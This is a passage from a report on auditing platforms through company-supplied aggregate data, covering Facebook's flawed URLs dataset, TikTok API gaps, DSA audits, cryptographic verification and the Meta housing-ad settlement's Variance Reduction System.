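Even an honest platform could make mistakes in building the system. Kifer and colleagues describe a query that runs slowly only if a particular person is in the data. The answer is noisy, but the running time reveals whether that person is included. They recommend making every query take about the same time. Testing can expose errors like this but can't prove that a system is private, so they also call for mathematical proofs and, where possible, public code.

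Imana and colleagues developed their proposal in theory and named a trial with a platform as the next step. Evans, King and colleagues propose a more general system for analysing restricted company and government data, also with mathematical privacy guarantees.

### How much protection is enough

The case for strict noise is that nobody can predict what else an attacker will know. Facebook first planned to protect the URLs dataset with k-anonymity, which makes each person's record look the same as those of at least k − 1 others. Privacy researchers objected that this provided no substantive guarantee. An attacker with another source of data may still learn about someone in the group, whereas differential privacy limits what the release adds to the attacker's knowledge, whatever she already has. This matters most for public tables, because a company can't take one back if someone later publishes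 a dataset that makes an attack possible.

King and Persily had expected to protect privacy by aggregating the data by link, vetting researchers and monitoring their analyses, which they thought was enough for academic research. They disagreed with Facebook's view that privacy law required more, and described differential privacy as "a technological solution to a political problem". But they acknowledged that Facebook, which had paid a $5 billion fine after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, would bear the consequences if their reading of the law was wrong.

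On this view, a company should first say who might attack the data, what they could learn and what other protections are in place. A vetted researcher who works on the company's computers is a smaller threat than an anonymous person with a downloaded file, because the company can see if she submits the same list twice with one name removed. Facebook's own practice also raised doubts about the need for noise on everything. It gave journalists and researchers counts of public shares through its CrowdTangle tool but added noise to the share counts in the URLs dataset. This inconsistency does not extend to views and clicks, which are private, unlike public posts.

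The two positions are closer than they seem. Kifer and colleagues regard differential privacy as the best available standard, but they also ask whether the harms it prevents are the ones that matter in a given case. Neither position justifies withholding a large total. If an auditor supplied a list with each person's race, Meta could report the numbers of Black and white viewers of her ad with an epsilon of 1. The noise on each count would have a standard deviation of 1.4 people, which is negligible for an ad with 1,500 viewers.

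The noise becomes a problem when the auditor runs many ads to the same list. If she ran 100 and Meta held the total epsilon to 1, each ad would get 0.01 under simple addition, and the standard deviation would rise to 141 people. Meta would have to allow a larger total, or the auditor would have to find new people for her later ads.

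## Checking figures supplied by the audited company

An auditor can allow for privacy noise if the company states its size, but she can't allow for people whom the company left out before it started counting. Suppose an ad reached 2,000 people and a faulty export drops half of them:

| | All viewers | Viewers in the faulty export |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,000 | 400 |
| Men | 1,000 | 600 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,000 |
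| Share of women | 50% | 40% |

The auditor receives only the last column. She can confirm that 400 and 600 make 1,000, and that 400 is 40% of the total, but she cannot check how the company counted the 400 and the 600. She also cannot tell from these figures that the ad reached women and men equally. Guidehouse, which reviews Meta's housing ads, is in much the same position because it works from totals that Meta supplies.

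Some errors can be detected because the figures contradict each other. *Anti-establishment sentiment on TikTok* (2025) describes posts for which TikTok's research tool returned no views but at least one like. People can't like a post without seeing it, so the researchers left view counts out of their analysis. Omitting half the viewers from the data would not create this kind of contradiction, so an auditor could not detect it by comparing the figures.

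### Facebook's missing users

Researchers began using the Facebook URLs dataset in February 2020 to study who saw and clicked on widely shared links. Facebook had told them that it covered all users. Alba (2021) reported in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* that it included only about half of US users, those who engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. The other half were missing from every count, so the figures were still consistent with one another.

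The error went unnoticed for about a year and a half. In August 2021, Facebook published a "Widely Viewed Content Report" on its most popular posts. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino compared the report with the data Facebook had given researchers and found they didn't match, according to Engadget's *Facebook has been giving misinformation researchers incomplete data*. At least one of them had to be wrong, but the mismatch didn't show which. Alice Marwick, another researcher, told Engadget that outsiders couldn't verify the new report either, because they had no access to the data behind it.

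Giglietto reported the problem to Facebook, which could check its own records. In September the company confirmed that the dataset was at fault, blamed a "technical error" and apologised. It said that data on other countries was unaffected.

Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* quotes a Washington Post report in which Gary King said at least 110 researchers had received the flawed data and dozens of papers relied on it. Nathaniel Persily, who had led the project with King, called the error "a fundamental breach of promises" and argued that governments should force companies to share data securely.

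Allen and colleagues had already found a sign of the error in July 2021, when they compared Facebook's dataset with a web panel. Even for the same links, fake news received 10% of clicks in Facebook's dataset and 7% in the panel. When Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Addendum to: Research note*, Facebook's corrected data also gave 7%. The missing users had clicked on fake news less often than the others.

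Smith (2021) reports in *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* that one researcher feared Facebook was deliberately undermining the research. But the error overstated how common fake news was on Facebook, which made the company look worse.

### How the omission changed published results

Guess, Aslett and colleagues (2021), in *Cracking Open the News Feed*, had used the dataset to study which Americans saw and shared different kinds of news. In a revised version in 2022, they reported how much of the activity in the full dataset had been present in the faulty one:

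| Type of news link | Views | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| All | 59.1% | 77.3% |
| Credible | 59.4% | 77.4% |
| Low-credibility | 56.7% | 77.1% |

Many of the estimates changed slightly, but the main patterns did not. The faulty data was missing similar proportions of credible and low-credibility news, so comparisons between the two were nearly right. For example, the ratio of credible to low-credibility views was only about 5% too high.

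The omission would have distorted other statistics more. The users whom Facebook left out accounted for 41% of the views but only 23% of the shares, so a researcher who calculated shares per view would have got a result 31% too high (0.773 / 0.591 = 1.31). She could not have known which of her results were affected until Facebook supplied the missing data.

Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner (2021), in *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019*, found that older and more conservative users were more likely to see potential misinformation. They added a note that their results describe only the half of US users with a political score. Facebook had also updated the dataset before they analysed it in May 2021. Their agreement required them to work on Facebook's servers, and they had no copy of an earlier version, so they couldn't verify what had changed.

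### Errors in later research tools

TikTok and Meta now offer research APIs, through which approved researchers can request data on public posts. An outsider can check some of these figures by opening the same post on the platform. Two teams did this for TikTok videos about tobacco and elections, using separate accounts. *Beyond the margin of error* (Pearson, Silver and colleagues, 2025) reports that in data collected before July 2024, the API often returned view counts too low by a factor of 100 or more. The counts of likes, comments and shares also differed from those on the website.

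Bai and Gu (2026), in *Harnessing Big Data, Hindered by Bias*, compared the API with figures collected by hand for videos by ten comedians. The averages per video were:

| | Collected by hand, 2023 | TikTok's API, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 3.90 million | 3.69 million |
| Likes | 545,000 | 550,000 |
| Comments | 3,376 | 4,240 |
| Shares | 13,500 | 28,500 |

The extra comments and shares may have accumulated between the two collections. The lower view count is harder to explain, because a video's views normally only go up. TikTok warns that API counts can be up to ten days out of date, but these videos were from 2020 to 2022.

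Whole videos can also be missing. Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's Research API*, started with about 260,000 videos from the viewing histories of volunteers. Even after repeated attempts, they could not get data on about one in eight, although those videos were still public. TikTok documents that it excludes videos from Canada, but the missing videos also included almost 10,000 ads, some of TikTok's own announcements and videos by very popular creators. The researchers sent TikTok examples, but TikTok had not publicly explained the missing videos when they published.

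A technical fault made the losses worse. Researchers can request up to 100 videos at a time, and when one had been deleted, the API sometimes failed to return others that were still public. Requesting the videos again individually or in different batches recovered about 12,000.

The problems continued into 2026. In *WhichTok?*, Jeon, Moy and colleagues (2026) tested a setting that is supposed to return matching videos in random order. They searched for videos from February 2026 with the hashtag "fyp". With the random setting on, the API returned 88 videos and indicated that there were no more. With it off, the same search returned 84 videos on the first page and more than 1,000 as it continued. TikTok's documentation doesn't mention this behaviour, so a researcher who used the random setting could have badly underestimated the number of matching videos.

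Jeon and colleagues also ran the same hashtag and keyword searches through Apify, a commercial tool that collects videos from TikTok's website. None of the videos it returned appeared in the API's results, and they had far more likes and views. The researchers caution that this doesn't show which sample better represents TikTok as a whole, because nobody outside the company has a complete list of videos to compare them with.

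Research access to Instagram posts has improved. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, recorded the posts shown to two test accounts around the 2024 US and 2025 German elections. The platforms' research tools could return about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. Much of the Instagram gap came from Meta's rule limiting full access to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta has since lowered the threshold to 100, which would exclude only 2.5% of the posts in the sample.

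Deletions are a more lasting problem. By March 2025, 54% of the political posts shown to the TikTok test account were still online, compared with 79% of the other posts. A researcher who collected the data then would have underestimated how much political content TikTok had shown the account. These figures come from one account, so the difference may not be the same for other users.

Bekavac and Mayer note that the European Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta both breached their duty to give researchers access to public data, partly because the data is incomplete or unreliable.

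### What the first DSA auditors tested

The audit firms that platforms hire under Article 37 of the DSA can ask for the records behind a total. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined how they used this access in the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. EY audited the first three and KPMG audited TikTok. The researchers looked at three rules that concern algorithms:

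| Rule | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how the feed selects posts | Compared the feed before and after a change of settings | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to find | Could not establish that the settings worked throughout the period |
| No ads that use profiling of known minors | Reported checking the sorting of users into minors and adults, but gave no accuracy figures | Relied on the age that users stated | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, because of a Commission investigation |
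| No ads that use profiling with sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers could not select such traits | Pointed to contracts that made others responsible for the data | Tested a filter that blocks ads with forbidden keywords |

The firms relied mainly on company documents, interviews with managers and inspection of settings. These sources can show that a control exists, but they are weaker evidence of what the algorithm does. A company's account of its algorithm can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

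The published reports leave several questions about feed ranking unanswered. EY reported that YouTube's settings influenced the feed, but not by how much. For Facebook and Instagram, it described no test of whether the settings changed the feed at all. None of the reports established whether turning off profiling stops all use of data about a person's behaviour, or whether a setting keeps working as the algorithm learns from new data. KPMG was the most candid about these gaps, writing that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to TikTok's system.

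KPMG gave TikTok a negative conclusion where it acknowledged such limits, while the other platforms received positive conclusions on similar evidence. A reader who compared only the conclusions might think TikTok complied less well, when KPMG may simply have demanded stronger proof.

The audit firms have a reasonable defence. They followed ISAE 3000, an international standard that permits inspection, interviews and observation. EU rules require relevant, sufficient and reliable evidence but set no threshold for it. The confidential versions of the reports may describe further tests, and auditors may have strengthened their methods since the first round of audits.

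The Commission also investigates platforms itself. In November 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breached the DSA through a "rabbit hole effect" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Euronews reported that the Commission wants TikTok to change the feed (*EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

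Solarova and colleagues want auditors to test live systems as well, with simulated minors and adults like those in *The DSA's Blind Spot*. If the minors don't see significantly fewer ads that match their interests than the adults do, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling them. This rule is too strict, because a platform that profiled nobody would show both groups similar ads and fail. A small test could also miss a real difference. The auditor would need to make a further comparison, such as whether minors interested in gaming see more gaming ads than minors interested in fitness.

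### Comparing independent sources

The known errors in the URLs dataset and the research APIs look accidental, but a company that can recognise an audit could return figures designed to pass it. Outsiders therefore need checks that don't depend on the company's honesty or competence.

Giglietto's method of comparing two releases takes the least work. If both releases are supposed to measure the same thing, a disagreement is strong evidence of a problem. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the figures are correct, since both releases may come from the same faulty records. If Facebook had also left the missing users out of its report on popular posts, the figures might have matched.

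A source the company doesn't control provides a better check on its figures. For example, an advertiser can compare the clicks Meta reports with the visits her website records. But she has to allow for people who click and leave before the page loads, and her website doesn't record how many people saw the ad without clicking. A web panel can cover views and clicks on many posts, but it may also have gaps.

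### Planting test items

An auditor can also create activity whose true amount she knows. She could publish a new post, ask 300 volunteers to open it once each, and check whether the platform reports 300 views. If the platform loses 1% of views at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 will be missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95). She needs a post that nobody else will see, because she can't separate other people's views from the volunteers'. A small test can also fail to reveal missing views if the platform adds noise to its counts for privacy or withholds counts below a minimum.

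A simpler check uses existing posts that should appear in the data. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues set up a public dashboard that requests ten popular TikTok videos from the API every day. Over a month, most of the videos were consistently unavailable through the API.

These tests measure how well a company counts the test items and others like them, but its data may still omit other kinds of activity. If all 300 volunteers had followed many political pages, Facebook's faulty system would have counted all of them, and the auditor would not have detected that the dataset lacked half the country's users.

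### Fixing the data in advance

Bailey and colleagues couldn't tell what Facebook had changed between versions of its dataset. A cryptographic commitment would at least show that something had changed. The company combines the data with a secret random number and runs them through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. It publishes the code and keeps the data. Changing even one record produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data that produces the same code. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the data and testing their guesses against the code.

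A reviewer who later gets access to the data and the random number can recalculate the code. If the result matches the published code, the company has not altered the data since publishing it. This would stop a company from quietly revising its records after an auditor asks an awkward question.

The company can also let people check individual records. It hashes each record separately to produce a code, keeps combining the codes in pairs until one remains, and publishes that one. To prove that Ana's viewing is included, it gives her the record and the codes needed to recalculate the published one. For a billion records, she needs only about 30 codes, and she can't learn from them what anyone else saw.

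A commitment doesn't show that the data was right or complete when the company fixed it. Facebook could have committed to the faulty dataset, and the code would still have matched. Checks by individual users would have exposed the error only if some of the missing users had looked for their own records. Such checks also wouldn't reveal that the company had counted some viewings twice.

### Proving the calculation

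A zero-knowledge proof can show researchers that a published total came from the company's data without revealing the records. The company publishes the program that produces the total, runs it on the data it has committed to, and generates a proof along with the total. Anyone can check the proof. If the total is not what the program gives for that data, the company has practically no chance of producing a proof that passes.

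The company could prove that its committed records list 2,000 viewers of an ad and label 800 of them "woman", and that it added the agreed privacy noise. The company first commits to a secret random number, and the auditor then supplies another. The program generates the noise from both numbers, so the company can't pick a convenient value and the auditor can't subtract the noise.

A proof covers only what happens after the commitment. If Facebook had committed to the dataset that was already missing half the users, every total would have passed the check. If it had committed to its full activity records, the published program would have had to include the step that removed those users, and researchers could have found it. Companies should therefore commit to the records as early as possible, before filtering them or adding them up.

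Even then, a proof can't detect a viewing the company never recorded or a man it labelled as a woman. Generating a proof also takes far more computing power than the calculation itself. This would be a serious obstacle to checking all the activity on Facebook, but much less of one to checking a single ad with a few thousand viewers.

These methods would work best together. The company should commit to its records before the auditor reveals which viewings she planted, so that it can't add missing ones afterwards. She then checks that the records include the planted viewings and uses a proof to verify that the published totals match those records. This tells her how accurately the company counted her volunteers' viewings, but she can extend that result to other users only if the volunteers resemble them.

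## The Meta housing-ad settlement as an audit of aggregate reports

A 2022 settlement between Meta and the US government relied on totals supplied by Meta to test whether the company was delivering housing ads fairly. From 2023, Meta had to show that the audience for most of these ads had roughly the same mix of genders and races as the people eligible to see them. The consultancy Guidehouse checked Meta's calculations, and outside researchers later tested the system by buying ads.

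### The lawsuit

The Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with discrimination in 2019, and the company chose to have a federal court decide the case. The Justice Department filed the lawsuit on June 21, 2022, along with a settlement the two sides had already negotiated. The court approved the settlement six days later. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* calls the lawsuit the department's first case against algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act.

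The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2022) objected to three parts of Facebook's ad system. Until at least 2019, Facebook let housing advertisers choose or exclude users by sex and by categories closely related to race. It also offered a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers. Even after Facebook removed sex from the tool's inputs, a list of male customers produced an audience that was more than 95% male. The third objection was to the delivery algorithm, which used data related to race and sex to predict who would respond to an ad.

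The government had tested the delivery algorithm with its own ads. It picked two neighbouring towns in New York, one more than 60% Black and the other more than 90% white, and ran more than 150 ads for homes in them. The audience had equal numbers of Black and white people who lived nearby and were similar in income, sex and age. Facebook delivered the ads more than 80,000 times, disproportionately showing homes in the mostly white town to white users and homes in the mostly Black town to Black users. In its complaint, the government calls the steering "substantial" without giving its size, and says that further tests ruled out users' expressed interest in one of the towns as the cause.

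The government also argued that past exclusion could affect later ads. People who could not see housing ads before 2019 could not click on them, so an algorithm that learned from those clicks would underestimate their interest.

Meta settled while denying wrongdoing. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum and about 32 seconds of its 2021 advertising revenue. It also agreed to stop offering the similar-customers tool for housing ads and to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which changes who sees an ad while the ad is running. The settlement would have lapsed if the two sides had not agreed on numerical targets for the VRS, which they did in January 2023.

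### How the settlement measures an ad

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) defines an ad's eligible audience as everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. The VRS then compares two figures for each group:

- The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ad impressions that the eligible audience received in those 30 days.
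- The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of the housing ad itself.

The settlement's "variance" is half the sum of the differences, which is not what statisticians mean by the word:

Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

The variance is roughly the share of an ad's impressions that Meta would have to move between groups to make the ratios for the eligible and actual audiences match. Meta calculates it once for men and women, using the gender on their profiles, and once for Black, Hispanic, white and other users, using BISG estimates of race.

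Take an ad for a flat with 1,000 eligible people, where the men use Facebook more than the women:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people | 500 | 500 |
| Impressions of any ad in 30 days | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| Eligible ratio | 60% | 40% |
| Impressions of this ad | 700 | 300 |
| Delivery ratio | 70% | 30% |

The variance is ½ × (10% + 10%), or 10%. This just meets the looser of the settlement's two thresholds, although women are half of the eligible people and got only 30% of the impressions. Heavy users have more chances to see any ad, which is a reason to weight people by their past impressions. But with this weighting, the VRS doesn't correct for differences in how much each group uses Meta.

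A small group can lose even more. Suppose Black users have an eligible ratio of 10% and white users 60%. If an ad reaches no Black users and white users get 70% of the impressions, the variance is again 10%.

Meta doesn't have to meet the thresholds for every ad. The targets are for "coverage", the share of housing ads with a variance at or below a threshold. They rose in stages during 2023. These are the figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024):

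| Variance | First target | Result, January–April 2023 | Final target | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Separate, slightly lower targets apply to all ads with at least 300 impressions. Meta once narrowly met one of these, when Guidehouse reported race coverage of 81.3% against a target of 80.1%.

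Coverage does not measure the direction of a difference. If women's delivery ratio were five points below their eligible ratio for every housing ad on Facebook, Meta would report 100% coverage at both thresholds, even though the errors would never cancel out and women would see fewer housing ads than the baseline implies.

The targets also don't restrict the algorithm's inputs. As Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor pointed out, the government had accused Meta both of using protected traits and of producing unequal results, but the remedy measures only results.

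### How the VRS changes bids

Imana and colleagues describe how the system works, drawing on Meta's technical papers:

1. An ad starts running after the advertiser has declared it as a housing ad.
2. After a certain number of impressions, Meta counts how many went to each group, adds random noise and calculates the variance. It repeats this as the ad runs.
3. When a user in the audience is about to see an ad, a machine-learning model decides whether to raise or lower the housing ad's bid for that user. The model receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's recorded gender or estimated race.

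Because the bid is part of an ad's total value in the auction, changing it can change the winner. Suppose an ad has a bid of $10 and a quality score worth $0.10, and its strongest competitor has a total value of $0.30. The size of the changes in this example is invented, since Meta does not report them:

| Predicted chance of a click | Usual total value | Changed bid | New total value |
|---|---|---|---|
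| 1% | $0.20, loses | $25 | $0.35, wins |
| 3% | $0.40, wins | $5 | $0.25, loses |

Showing the ad to a user whose group has seen too little of it reduces the variance, and so does withholding it from a user whose group has seen too much. Only the first change brings the ad to someone new. The advertiser sees neither the changes nor their effect on the cost.

The VRS can't correct the delivery of a housing ad that nobody has identified as one. Meta checks for undeclared housing ads, and the settlement required it to regularly report how many it had missed in a sample.

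### What Guidehouse could check

Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse a table with one row for each housing ad that had at least 300 impressions. Each row contained a coded ID, the eligible audience's past impressions by group, the ad's own impressions by group, and Meta's calculation of the variance. Guidehouse applied Meta's formula to these counts and compared its coverage figures with Meta's. In both the first report and the one for mid-2024, the difference was 0.0% for every target. Because Guidehouse used Meta's counts, this rules out a mistake in Meta's arithmetic but not in the counts themselves.

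Guidehouse had no internal access, ran no test ads and received no figures on costs. It reports that individual-level data for the period was "not available". Because of storage limits, Meta kept the full eligible audience for an ad only briefly before drawing a sample of up to 6,000 users from it, so a later reviewer couldn't rebuild the baseline from the complete audience.

The settlement formally gave the reviewer, Guidehouse, more power than this. It required Meta to provide whatever was "necessary to verify compliance" and allowed disputes over access to go to court. But the targets concerned only impressions, so this wording gave Guidehouse little basis for demanding data on reach or prices.

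To examine the steps before the totals, Guidehouse invented a set of users and ads and had Meta process them 30 times. It then calculated the same results without privacy noise. In the 2023 test, the noise made a large difference:

| Variance by estimated race | Coverage without noise | Average coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5% | 54.2% | 32.9% |
| At most 10% | 96.0% | 85.3% |

For one ad, the calculated variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% across the 30 runs, even though the ad's impressions never changed. With that much variation, an outsider could learn little about a single ad from the figure.

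Meta argued that noise makes its results look worse on average, and there is good reason to expect this. If the eligible and delivery ratios are identical, the true variance is zero, so noise can only raise the measured variance. But if the true variance is 12%, noise is about as likely to lower the measured variance as to raise it, and a reduction of two points would turn a failure into a pass.

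In 2024 Guidehouse identified two situations in which noise could raise coverage. The first is when more ads are just above a threshold than just below it. The second is when many ads have few impressions, because Meta replaces negative counts with zero. Guidehouse ruled out the first because it found more ads just below the thresholds than just above them, but the figures it used already contained the noise.

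It is unclear whether Guidehouse knew the size of the noise. Guidehouse writes that the January 2023 agreement on targets defines it, but Imana and colleagues write that Meta did not share it with the reviewer. They also warn that Meta could blame the noise for any conflict between its numbers and the results of an outside test.

Other problems were easier to assess. Meta leaves some impressions out of the race figures, for example when it doesn't know a user's area or fewer than 100 adults live there, and it leaves users of unknown gender out of the gender figures. For 1.67% of ads, the race and gender totals of actual impressions differed by more than 20%. Guidehouse recalculated coverage as if all of these ads had failed. For ads with at least 300 impressions, race coverage at the 10% threshold fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target. This worst-case calculation works well with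 aggregate data because it doesn't require a guess about the missing users. But it only covers gaps that are visible in the totals, so it would miss an error that affected both totals equally.

Guidehouse's standard for sample size was weaker. It treated 385 users as enough to represent an eligible audience because that gives a margin of error of five percentage points, which is as wide as the stricter variance threshold. Most samples should have been much more accurate, since 6,000 users give a margin of about 1.3 points before accounting for weighting by impressions.

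The reviewer also had to accept Meta's racial labels. In North Carolina, about half the people whom BISG labelled Black at the 50% threshold were not Black. Errors this frequent could make an ad's delivery look more balanced than it was, and recalculating the variance from the same labels would not reveal them.

### The same ad with and without the VRS

Unlike Guidehouse, Imana and colleagues bought ads. They ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which should switch on the VRS, and once undeclared. Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads, so the researchers instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services.

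Each of the six ads was tested for race and for gender on three audiences, making 36 pairs. Each ad had a budget of $20, ran for 24 hours and received an average of about 1,500 impressions. The two versions in each pair went to separate lists of North Carolina voters so that the ads would not compete with each other.

The VRS reduced the variance for race in all 18 pairs that measured it, from above 10% to below 10%, and in 15 of them to below 5%. For gender, the VRS had less to correct, because 15 of the 18 undeclared ads already had a variance below 5%.

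Part of this improvement comes from the method itself. The researchers couldn't see the eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of all the ads that ran with the VRS, which gave 42% for Black users and 45% for men. If the VRS had consistently delivered ads to audiences that were 30% Black, the estimate would have been 30%, and the system would have looked just as accurate. Meta's estimates of how many people on the lists had accounts provide some reassurance, since about 43% of those people were Black, close to the researchers' 42%. But these estimates count people, whereas the settlement weights them by impressions.

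The averages can't explain how much the audience for a single ad changed. On all three lists, the hair-product ad's audience was 60–65% Black without the VRS and 43–44% Black when the ad was declared as housing. Different competition for the separate audiences could account for some of the gap, but probably not for one this large on all three lists. The declaration might also change delivery by some means other than the VRS, and the advertiser couldn't detect this.

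Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, so the researchers reran the hair-product ad under each label. The audiences were 55–60% Black, much closer to the result without the VRS, and the estimated variance stayed above 10%. This is weak evidence about job and credit ads in general because it comes from one ad on three audiences. Still, Meta had published no targets for these categories, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the VRS had failed or was working as Meta intended.

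### Fewer people for the same budget

Across the 36 pairs, the ads with the VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more. The higher cost mostly follows from the lower reach, because an advertiser who spends the same $20 to reach 9.8% fewer people pays about 11% more per person.

Imana and colleagues were concerned about levelling down, which means making groups more equal by reducing what the better-off group gets without helping the other. In four of the six pairs for the hair-product ad, both compared groups lost viewers. In the corrected version of the paper, the researchers note that they had miscalculated reach and cost for men in this part of the analysis. They state that the correction does not change their conclusions.

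A higher price per person is not necessarily a fault, because a landlord will pay more to reach Black users if it costs more to show them ads. The researchers object that the VRS passes the whole cost to advertisers and that the settlement does not require Meta to maintain the number of people reached.

The researchers also tested a cheaper way of balancing an audience, splitting the $20 equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women and running a separate campaign for each group. In the vast majority of comparisons with the VRS, this reached more people of each race and gender at a lower cost per person. Most advertisers don't know their audience's race, but Meta could split the budget for them using the estimates it already makes. The researchers caution that equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, and they do not present the method as a finished replacement for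 the VRS.

These effects may be larger or smaller for a property company with a budget of $20,000. Such an advertiser would compete for far more users at different prices, and none of the test ads were for housing.

### What the chosen totals allow

Because the settlement counts impressions, Meta could meet its targets without giving more people a chance to see an ad. Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%. An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. Guidehouse could not have noticed this, since its table has no reach figures. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach instead.

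The coverage targets also count every ad above the minimum equally, regardless of how many impressions it has. Meta may miss the 10% race threshold for 19% of the ads with more than 1,000 impressions, and those could be the largest ones. To see how much this might matter, the researchers sampled about 33,000 US political ads from 2024, with a combined 1.3 billion impressions. The largest 19% of the ads had 79% of the impressions. Meta may miss the 5% threshold for 39% of ads, and the largest 39% in the sample had 90% of the impressions.

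This is a calculation of what the rules permit, and nobody has shown that Meta exempted its largest customers. Housing ads may also vary less in size than political ads. Guidehouse's results suggest that bigger ads did slightly better, with race coverage of 85.5% for ads above 1,000 impressions and 83.8% for all ads above 300. But neither figure isolates the few ads with millions of impressions. Guidehouse had each ad's impression count, so it could have calculated the share of impressions that came from ads meeting the threshold. The researchers recommend that the reviewer check for this and that regulators set separate targets for small and large advertisers.

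### The case for the system

The government mainly argues that the settlement changed ad delivery itself. A 2019 settlement with civil rights groups had restricted how housing advertisers could target users but left the delivery algorithm unchanged. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* concluded that the VRS would "substantially reduce" the differences between eligible and actual audiences. It added that a court had never before overseen Meta's ad targeting and delivery. Without the settlement, the government would have had to win a lawsuit before it could require any change.

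Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) presents the VRS as a step towards more equitable ads and cites Guidehouse's first verification as evidence that it met the agreed standards. The outside tests support the narrower claim that the VRS makes the racial mix of an ad's audience more even, but they don't show that compliance means more people saw housing ads.

Meta also had a privacy reason for working with totals. It does not keep users' race in its database, and it proposed using race only in aggregate measurements so that nobody could identify individuals. A file listing each viewer's estimated race would be sensitive even if many of the estimates were wrong. Imana and colleagues question how much privacy the noise adds, because anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can make the same estimate with public data. The reviewer was also the only outsider who received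 the figures, presumably under strict confidentiality terms.

### Whether oversight has ended

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Letter to the Hon. John G. Koeltl* (2023) gave the settlement's end date as June 27, 2026. Searches of the web, news reports and court dockets up to early December 2026 found nothing from the court, the department, Meta or the press on whether oversight ended that day or whether the VRS still runs. The parties could have asked the court to change the date, so oversight may not have ended as scheduled.

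The public record had become sparse well before then. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the last of which covers May to August 2024. The settlement still required Meta to report to the reviewer and the government every four months, but it did not require Meta to publish those reports.

If the settlement ended on schedule, it no longer obliges Meta to run the VRS or to keep the data it gave Guidehouse. An outsider could look for signs that the VRS is still running by repeating the 2025 experiment, which would cost $1,440 for all 36 pairs at $20 an ad. If ads declared as housing still reached a more racially balanced audience than the same ads without the declaration, Meta would probably still be adjusting their delivery.

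## Obtaining individual records from volunteers, test accounts and the law

Repeating the 2025 experiment would again give the auditor only totals. To learn which users could have seen an ad and didn't, or who saw it several times, she needs individual records. If the company won't share them, she can collect them from users, create test accounts, or rely on a law that requires the company to share them.

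### Browser extensions and the size of a panel

Volunteers can install a browser extension, a small program that copies each post and ad shown on their screen and sends the copies to researchers. The platform doesn't have to agree to this or supply any data.

Gauthier and colleagues used one in their experiment on X, which let them see that the ranked feed had also changed people's chronological feeds. X's public view counts could not have shown this, because they combine everyone who saw a post.

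The main weakness of a volunteer panel is its small size. In the earlier example, each ad was aimed at 30,000 people and reached 6.5% of them, or about 1,950. At the same rate, an ad aimed at a panel of 1,000 volunteers would reach about 65. With so few viewers, the share of women in two ads' audiences has to differ by about 17 percentage points, instead of about three, to pass the usual significance test. A panel of this size would probably have missed even the largest skew in the 2024 college audit.

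Even 65 is optimistic, because it assumes that every volunteer is in the ad's audience. An auditor who recruits 1,000 users at random from a country with 30 million can expect only one of them to be in an audience of 30,000.

A panel is more useful for studying many ads together. If each volunteer sees 50 job ads over a few months, the auditor has 50,000 viewings. These contain less information than 50,000 viewings by different people, because the ads that one person sees tend to be alike. A standard formula adjusts for this:

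Effective number of viewings = n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of volunteers, m is the number of ads each one sees, and ρ is the correlation between ads shown to the same person. If ρ is 0.1, the panel provides as much information as about 8,500 independent viewings. With equal numbers of women and men, that is enough to detect a gap of about two percentage points between them in the share of job ads that are for well-paid jobs. But some of this gap could come from the advertisers' targeting, which an auditor who runs paired ads can hold constant.

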